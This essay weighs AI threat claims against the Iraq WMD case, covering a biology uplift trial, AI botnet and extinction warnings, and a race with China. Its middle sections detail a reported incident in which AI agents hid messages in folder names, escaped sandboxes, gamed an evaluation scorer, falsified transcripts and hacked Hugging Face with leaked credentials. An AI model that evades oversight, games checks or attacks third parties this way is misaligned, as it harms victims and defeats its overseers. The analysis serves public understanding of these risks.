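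So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a further analysis, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made people less successful, to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, and a tenfold one does not fit the results.

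The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial, and a small effect is convenient for its members. But the researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which made it hard to pick a flattering one afterwards.

The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. It ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since people with more practice or better tools might get more out of the models. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory. No similar trial with 2026 models seems to be public, but a laboratory that could get those models without their filters could repeat the experiment.

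### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could do so.

The phrase "cannot rule out" comes from the way companies rate danger. A company sets a threshold and looks for tests that would show that a model is safely below it. An easy test is enough as long as models fail it, because a model that cannot do the easy task cannot do the dangerous one. Once a model passes the test, the company can no longer use it to show that the model is safe, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous. "Cannot rule out" therefore describes the limits of the company's tests and gives no probability.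 For example, Hong and colleagues could not rule out that AI made success 2.5 times as likely, but this should not be reported as a finding that it did.

Between 7 August and 1 September 2026, OpenAI moved from this wording, which expressed its uncertainty, to a firm Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was a claim about what the model could do. When it made the first statement, OpenAI also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters.

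The firm rating is the bolder claim and the easier to test. An evaluator with the unfiltered model could check whether the model fails against well-protected systems, but an outsider could hardly show that OpenAI was wrong to be unsure.

Bush similarly required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed. Iraq had destroyed many of the records it would have needed, and it suffered the consequences of failing to prove it. But an AI company that cannot rule out a danger restricts its own product, and it can build a harder test to find out more. Ruling out a danger is a sensible standard for deciding whether to release a model, but it is misleading for others to cite a company's failure to meet that standard as evidence that the danger is likely.

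### When a model may recognise the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour during testing may not continue afterwards. This resembles Rumsfeld's argument about the inspections. If bad behaviour in a test shows that a model is dangerous, and good behaviour shows only that it is hiding something, no test can reassure anyone.

It is reasonable to suspect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, as long as people treat this as a factual question that needs its own evidence. Researchers can compare the model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in one that looks like ordinary work, and compare both with records of real use. If the model behaves the same way in all of them, clean results deserve more trust. Someone who still dismisses every clean result has made the suspicion impossible to disprove.

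Alarming results can also mislead if the model recognizes the test, because it may treat the scenario as a game and do things it would not do elsewhere. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic's researchers have found leading models committing blackmail and assisting fraud in controlled experiments. A critic who discounts reassuring results because the model may have recognized the test should discount these findings for the same reason. Otherwise the critic is holding reassuring evidence to a higher standard than alarming evidence, which is one of Kaufmann's signs of an inflated threat.

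### The botnet warning

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, based his warning on the July attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" and hold it with a lasting botnet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He published the essay on 12 September 2026, so the period runs from March to September 2027.

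The warning is about what a swarm could do, so it would not be refuted if 2027 passes without incident. It also assumes that AI keeps improving at its present rate, but the essay asks companies to slow down. If they do slow down and no such swarm appears, Amodei could fairly say that people had listened.

Gary Marcus called the idea of a vulnerable internet absurd, and Moskovsky Komsomolets summarises two further reasons he gave. He could not see how a takeover would happen without glaring negligence by the developers. He also doubted that anyone but a state could disable or control Cloudflare, Google or Amazon's cloud business for long. Much of the internet runs on their computers.

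The point about negligence is not very reassuring, because critics of the warning also blame negligence for the Hugging Face attack, and if carelessness let one swarm out, it could let out another. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, calls the security around OpenAI's agents "extremely lax".

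Marcus's argument about infrastructure is better. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Misra agrees with Alan Woodward that the internet's variety protects it, since there is "no central switch to flip". But the world depends on a few suppliers for some things. In 2024 one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel says agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. That would be a serious disaster, but far less than holding the entire internet.

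The strongest technical objection concerns computing power. A traditional botnet costs its owner very little to run, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Sabin. An AI swarm also needs models and the computers to run them. The supplier of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use a freely available model still have to find the computers. Niels Rogge, an engineer who has worked at Hugging Face, blamed the July attack partly on the enormous computing power that OpenAI's agents had.

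Anthropic answered this objection in a post in October. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that the company experimented with models of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or fewer, which are small by current standards. These models could already perform many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines. They struggled to complete the whole process reliably, but did spread across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models could pool the computing power of cheap hijacked devices, and that they might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

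Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Small models are also worse at hacking than the ones Amodei had in mind, so their ability to spread would not show that they could defeat well-defended networks.

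Amodei gave few specifics, and Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the useful question was what "take over" means in practice. The claim has at least three versions, and each could be wrong in a different way.

| Version of the claim | What would count as failure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Small models can copy themselves from machine to machine without help. | They still cannot reliably complete the whole process on a test network. | End of 2026 |
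| A swarm of the best models could keep a large botnet running. | In a realistic simulation with the models' safeguards off, defenders remove it or cut off its computing power. | September 2027 |
| Such a swarm could take over the entire internet. | It cannot spread between networks with different equipment, or cannot hold the largest providers. | September 2027 |

By the middle of October 2026, nobody had reported an AI botnet on anything like this scale. This is not evidence against Amodei's claim, because the period it covers had not yet begun. Anthropic's replication claim was due to come true first, and other researchers could test it by repeating the company's experiments with freely available models of the same size.

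Evidence for the middle version would matter even if the last version failed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack did not have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

### A 10 percent chance of extinction

In a figure published on 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. That decade ends in 2036.

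Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects to all such figures. According to udn's account of the *Guardian* article, she argues that they are unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them, and that the lack of concrete examples of how a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity makes the problem worse.

Waiting ten years can teach us almost nothing about which estimate of extinction risk is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent, another puts it at one in 10,000, and a listener thinks each equally likely to be right. The first expert gives survival a 90 percent chance and the second gives it 99.99 percent, so if humanity survives, the listener should think it about 47 percent likely that the first expert was right, down from 50. If humanity went extinct, nobody would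 be left to learn from it.

A single day's weather can't refute a forecaster's 10 percent chance of rain either. We trust the forecast because we can look back over hundreds of days with that forecast and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Forecasts of extinction can't build up such a record. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, about half of whom gave figures like Hubinger's, were mostly academics with no company affiliation. This is good evidence for his argument that the fear did not start as company marketing, but the researchers' agreement doesn't test whether the figures are accurate.

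The best reply to Khlaaf is that the reasoning behind the number can be tested in parts. Warnings of extinction usually begin with an AI that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and treats people as obstacles. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine told to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Such a disaster would require AI systems to take harmful actions nobody asked for, hide those actions, and become too capable for people to stop. Evidence about each of these could appear long before an extinction.

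The Hugging Face attack provided evidence on the first two. OpenAI's agents attacked a target that nobody had assigned them, and The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that they used message boards they had secretly built to plan attempts at a cover-up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That percentage is as hard to check as Hubinger's, but the attack proved wrong anyone who had expected AI agents not to do such things without instructions.

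Misra reads the same event differently. He told Boston 25 News that the agents had done exactly what they were trained to do and had communicated because their training rewarded it. The two readings lead to different expectations. If the main fault was poor security, such incidents should become rare once companies isolate their agents properly. If training gives agents unintended goals, they will keep looking for ways around stronger barriers. Both sides could say now which incidents over the next year would change their minds.

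Cotra also warned that later swarms might cover their tracks better, so there might never be another warning as clear. She may be right, but believers in the threat could use this argument to explain away a year without incidents as easily as officials explained away empty searches in Iraq, unless investigators look for hidden activity and report what they find.

The other strong reply is that people have to decide how to prevent a catastrophe before they can measure how often it happens. Governments worked to avoid nuclear war without data on how often one occurs. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, adds that once people have built an AI more capable than themselves, it will be almost impossible to go back. Applying Khlaaf's standard to policy would rule out precautions against anything that can happen only once.

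That reply justifies taking precautions, but it doesn't establish how much to give up for them. An article in Homeland Security News Wire argues that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction, and that the severity of an outcome reveals little about its probability. The one percent doctrine had the same flaw. A precaution such as outside testing is easy to defend across a wide range of probabilities, but a long halt to AI development needs a better estimate of the probability because it would also delay whatever medicines and other benefits AI might bring.

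### How physicists settled a worst case in 1942

The same article offers the early work on the atomic bomb as a model. In 1942 physicists realised that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to start a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. They could not test this by experiment, because a single failure would have destroyed life on Earth. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945.

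The calculation worked because the physicists faced one mechanism that obeyed known laws. They could assume that the nuclei in the air reacted at more dangerous rates than expected and check whether the fire still died out, so they did not need to know the exact rates. There is no comparable theory of superintelligent AI. It could cause harm in many ways, some of which nobody has thought of, and an argument that rules out one of them does not rule out the rest.

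Some claims about AI can be tested with this kind of reasoning. Each parameter of a 30-billion-parameter model can be compressed to about half a byte, so one copy takes up roughly 15 gigabytes. If each hijacked television could spare one gigabyte, fifteen of them could hold a copy, and 1,200 agents with a copy each would need 18,000 televisions. Criminals have assembled botnets of several hundred thousand devices, so lack of memory does not rule the scheme out. Slow connections between homes might, because the fifteen televisions would have to exchange data constantly for the model to work. An engineer could test this by measuring how slowly such a model would run.

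RAND's researchers similarly examined the routes to extinction one at a time. The Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times reports that they think AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, but their scenario for a biological attack still had people overseeing it and carrying it out. Their conclusion about nuclear weapons assumed that governments would keep AI out of launch decisions. These conclusions are less certain than a physical calculation, but others can check the assumptions behind each one.

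### How well have forecasters done?

When a claim can't yet be tested, we may have to rely on forecasts, and forecasters have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent results on AI tests suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

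In the biology trial, by contrast, experts and superforecasters overestimated both the success rates and the help that AI would give. Before the results were known, they predicted that 27 percent of the AI users would finish the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

One trial cannot establish a pattern, particularly when so few people completed the tasks. But the two records are compatible, because a model can improve quickly on tests while the people who use it still struggle to grow cells. So an expert's feeling that AI will not advance so fast deserves little weight against Amodei's warning. Objections about computing power and the variety of networks deserve more, because they concern obstacles outside the model that higher test scores do not remove.

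## Which AI claims resemble the Iraq case most, and which least?

The prominent AI warning most like the case against Iraq came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in September 2026 that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. As with Iraq, a government was describing a foreign rival, its agencies kept some of the evidence secret, and it wanted the country to hurry. Warnings about AI agents that act without permission resemble the Iraq case least, because several companies have admitted that their agents did this and outside researchers have read some of the records.

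### If China took the lead

In Washington on 8 September, Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and suggested that the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that in June Bessent had ranked the danger of China getting ahead above job losses and unsafe AI.

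For Bessent to be right, China would have to overtake the United States, keep its lead, and gain enough from it to make American defences useless. His advice also assumes that China would refuse to slow down whatever Americans did.

Outsiders can check China's position in AI much better than they could check Iraq's stockpiles. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and test them. Bloomberg describes these models as nearly as powerful as American ones and far cheaper to use.

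Other evidence suggests that China is still behind. On the day Bessent spoke, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024. Training on a better model's answers can help a developer catch up cheaply, but it is unlikely to put the developer ahead. Chinese companies also still want American chips. By May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

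There is less evidence about China's aims. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China would never let any country achieve "AI dominance" and was pursuing leadership for that reason. A foreign ministry spokesman said in May that China and the United States should cooperate on developing and governing AI. Public statements prove little about a government's plans, but neither of these shows an intention to use AI to ruin the United States.

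Bessent's claim does badly on all four of Kaufmann's tests.

**Plausibility.** Many experts would accept that a Chinese lead in AI could be dangerous. The stronger claim, that the United States could never recover, depends on an AI far more capable than any that exists. The nearest precedent also counts against it, since the United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but could not stop the Soviet Union from building them. For the American defence budget to stop mattering, China would also need a way to disable American nuclear submarines.

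Bessent gave the alarming answer to all four questions and treated the whole sequence as settled. If each answer had an even chance of being right and the questions were unrelated, all four would be right only one time in sixteen. The questions are partly linked, so the true chance could be higher.

Bessent applies a double standard. Like people who warn of extinction, he relies on how bad an outcome would be, but he treats his own worst case as a reason for haste and ranks the dangers of unsafe AI below it. By September, outsiders had far better evidence of agents escaping control than of an approaching Chinese victory. His government's approval of the chip sales to China also fits poorly with the belief that nothing else would matter if China won, although supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

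**Circular reasoning.** In June Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and concluded that the United States had to stay ahead. If China had refused to talk, he could have called that a sign that China was racing.

Bloomberg thought that Bessent was addressing Americans who objected to large data centres near their homes. If so, he was shifting the argument from electricity prices to national survival, much as officials in 2002 shifted the argument over Iraq from containment to the threat of an attack at home. This did not obviously work, since voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres that November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

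The best case for fearing a rival's lead in AI is that AI might eventually do most of the work of improving AI. If two countries' research speeds both double every six months, a country that starts out twice as fast stays twice as fast. But if automated research cuts the leader's doubling time to three months while the follower's stays at six, the leader will be eight times as fast after a year and 32 times as fast after two. A government that waited for proof of such a gap might find it too late to catch up.

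The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader, and the American agencies complained that Chinese companies do. It is also a better argument for protecting models and chips from theft than for refusing to pause. Dario Amodei also fears a Chinese lead, but he still asked companies to slow down.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent (an AI model that uses software tools) has to break into a program and retrieve a code called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on these tasks with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, which stored software packages.

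According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May, and had tricked it into giving them internet access. One team noticed in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

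On 8 July agents set up a new message board by hiding messages in the names of folders. Most of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The benchmark's code was public, so the agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the benchmark's research paper, and they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they decided to find out how the scorer worked.

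The search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made the company's servers leak information, then ran their own commands on those servers. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

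OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The agents had gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they got the flags.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because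 they thought it would help their peers.

Wijk and colleagues also reported findings that make the incident look less alarming. They estimated that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with transcripts, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The Nation wrote of attempts at a "cover-up", which suggests more deception of humans than the investigators found.

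The claim that agents can cause harm nobody ordered therefore passes the four tests:

- *Plausibility:* The victim, the developer and outside investigators agree on the main events, and OpenAI's admission was against its interest.
- *Repeated worst cases:* The investigators reported the agents' failures and limits as well as their successes.
- *Double standards:* Wijk and colleagues recorded that one agent had declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.
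- *Circular reasoning:* The evidence consists of messages, commands and stolen credentials, and does not depend on assuming that AI is hostile.

People can still inflate what the attack shows. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 percent of them. Most of the others probably never found it. But more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, so the low overall share is not very reassuring.

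The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI had asked for an analysis covering only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators spent six days at the company, which could remove any non-public information from their report. They said that they had noted any important removals. They took no payment, though SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. They relied on AI agents for part of the analysis, and acknowledged that these had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

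METR has since asked for investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains. This would help settle whether OpenAI's main mistake was weak security or how it trained the model.

### Playing down a real threat

People can also underrate a threat by ignoring expert opinion or judging evidence by a one-sided standard. Outsiders made this kind of mistake about Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. The same four tests apply to this mistake, with the best case replacing the worst case.

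OpenAI told the agents in the Hugging Face swarm to pass a test. It did not tell them to attack Hugging Face, and some agents noted that this was probably unauthorised. Reporters answering readers' questions in Formosa Deportiva wrote that the swarm was doing what it was told, which is true of the test but not of the attack. They were right to warn against attributing human feelings to software, but a hacked company has the same problem whether or not the attacker has intentions.

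The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the idea that AI could cause human extinction "massively, colossally dumb" in 2023, according to Klippenstein. About half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' later survey gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Even if the survey greatly overstated the field's worry, many disinterested experts were far less dismissive than Ng.

Reassurance about AI can be circular too. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A critic who dismisses insiders' warnings as sales talk, and outsiders' warnings as the result of believing that sales talk, would discount every warning regardless of the evidence.

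Companies can also use secrecy to reassure. Researchers told reporters that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used code repository, and tried to steal credentials there. According to The Nation, OpenAI confirmed the incident but called the agents' actions "benign". That may be true, but the company holds much of the evidence and has an interest in the incident being seen as harmless.

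### Who warns, and what they ask for

Cheney and others who warned about Saddam's weapons in 2002 wanted to use force against another country. Many who warn about AI instead want limits on their own work, though such limits may also serve their companies' interests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training. Amodei asked for a slower pace that would apply to Anthropic too.

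In 2002 the White House campaigned to alarm the public about Iraq, but governments are often sceptical of claims about AI threats. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill by a Republican, Doug Fiefia, that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trump later ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to try to improve the technology's reputation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

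The proposed remedies also differ widely in how easily a government could reverse them.

| Remedy | Harm if the warning is wrong | How hard it would be to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and compulsory incident reports | Expense and some delay | A legislature can repeal the rules. |
| A working way to shut systems down | Engineering work | Easy |
| Government power to block a model's release | Loss of useful products, and possible favouritism | Harder, because officials seldom give up powers |
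| A long pause in frontier development | Delayed medicines and other benefits | Possible, but lost time does not come back |
| Racing to stay ahead of China | Weaker precautions against accidents | Hard, once companies have released powerful models |
| Control of advanced AI by a few officials or companies | Less competition, and fewer people able to object | Very hard, because those in control would have to agree |

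Proposals to concentrate control of AI need much stronger proof than proposals for testing rules, because the people who gained control would also decide which evidence to release and whether the emergency was over. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws. If a later administration misused such a law, states would have less power to respond.

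Calls to ban superintelligence are harder to compare with the Iraq case. A ban would stop everyone, including the leading companies, from building it, but enforcing the ban might require intrusive inspections, and the body that ran them could become very powerful.

### Can a shock empower people with older plans?

In a 2025 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, drew a lesson for AI policy from the Iraq war. He argued that before September 11, the people who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one of several factions in the administration. The attacks made them dominant because their general outlook now seemed right, even though Iraq had not been involved. The government generalised from hijacked aircraft to the threat of much worse attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and then handled the war badly.

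Shlegeris thought an AI disaster could work in the same way. An AI-assisted terrorist attack, for example, might empower people who mainly fear an AI takeover, although it would not show that they were right. They might then choose bad policies or carry out reasonable ones badly. Shlegeris said he was not an expert on the war. His organisation studies how to control AI that might turn against people, so he was warning about a mistake his own side could make.

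His claim that Americans did not call for an invasion until the administration argued for one is doubtful, because 74 percent already supported an invasion in November 2001. The shock affected the public as well as officials.

The months after the Hugging Face attack only partly support Shlegeris's argument. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had proposed a national AI law that would suspend state rules for three years. By November Trahan was revising their later bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. A plan that predated the shock became stricter, as Shlegeris would expect. But incident reports and audits directly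 address what OpenAI's agents did, whereas invading Iraq did not address what al-Qaeda had done.

The administration's response looks more like 2002. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its task is to keep the United States ahead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Nine days later, the Justice Department set up a task force with similar aims, which will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

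In June, weeks before the attack, Bessent had called China the biggest risk, so here too officials were pursuing an older plan after a new event. But this faction already ran the government before the attack. The administration also did not ignore safety, and AI companies that met its officials voluntarily pledged to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Still, the official who oversees the agencies that assess China's AI now also leads a body whose purpose is based on the assumption that the United States must win.

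Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in September that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterm elections. In November Democrats won both chambers, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combined fear of AI with anger about local construction, so the poll can't show how much the Hugging Face attack mattered to voters.

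By early December lawmakers still had not agreed on the core of a bill, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Some of the language had become more drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the government should treat AI as a national emergency, and a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development. But Congress had not yet given anyone the sweeping authority it gave Bush thirteen months after September 11. The same interval after the Hugging Face attack would end in August 2027.

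A reader who replied to Shlegeris suggested that people would respond more calmly to an AI accident than to September 11 because an accident would have no obvious villain, and that they might treat it more like a bridge collapse. The response to the Hugging Face attack has mostly fit that prediction. A disaster that officials could blame on China would be closer to the Iraq case because it would combine a recent shock, a foreign enemy and a government that had already decided to go faster on AI.
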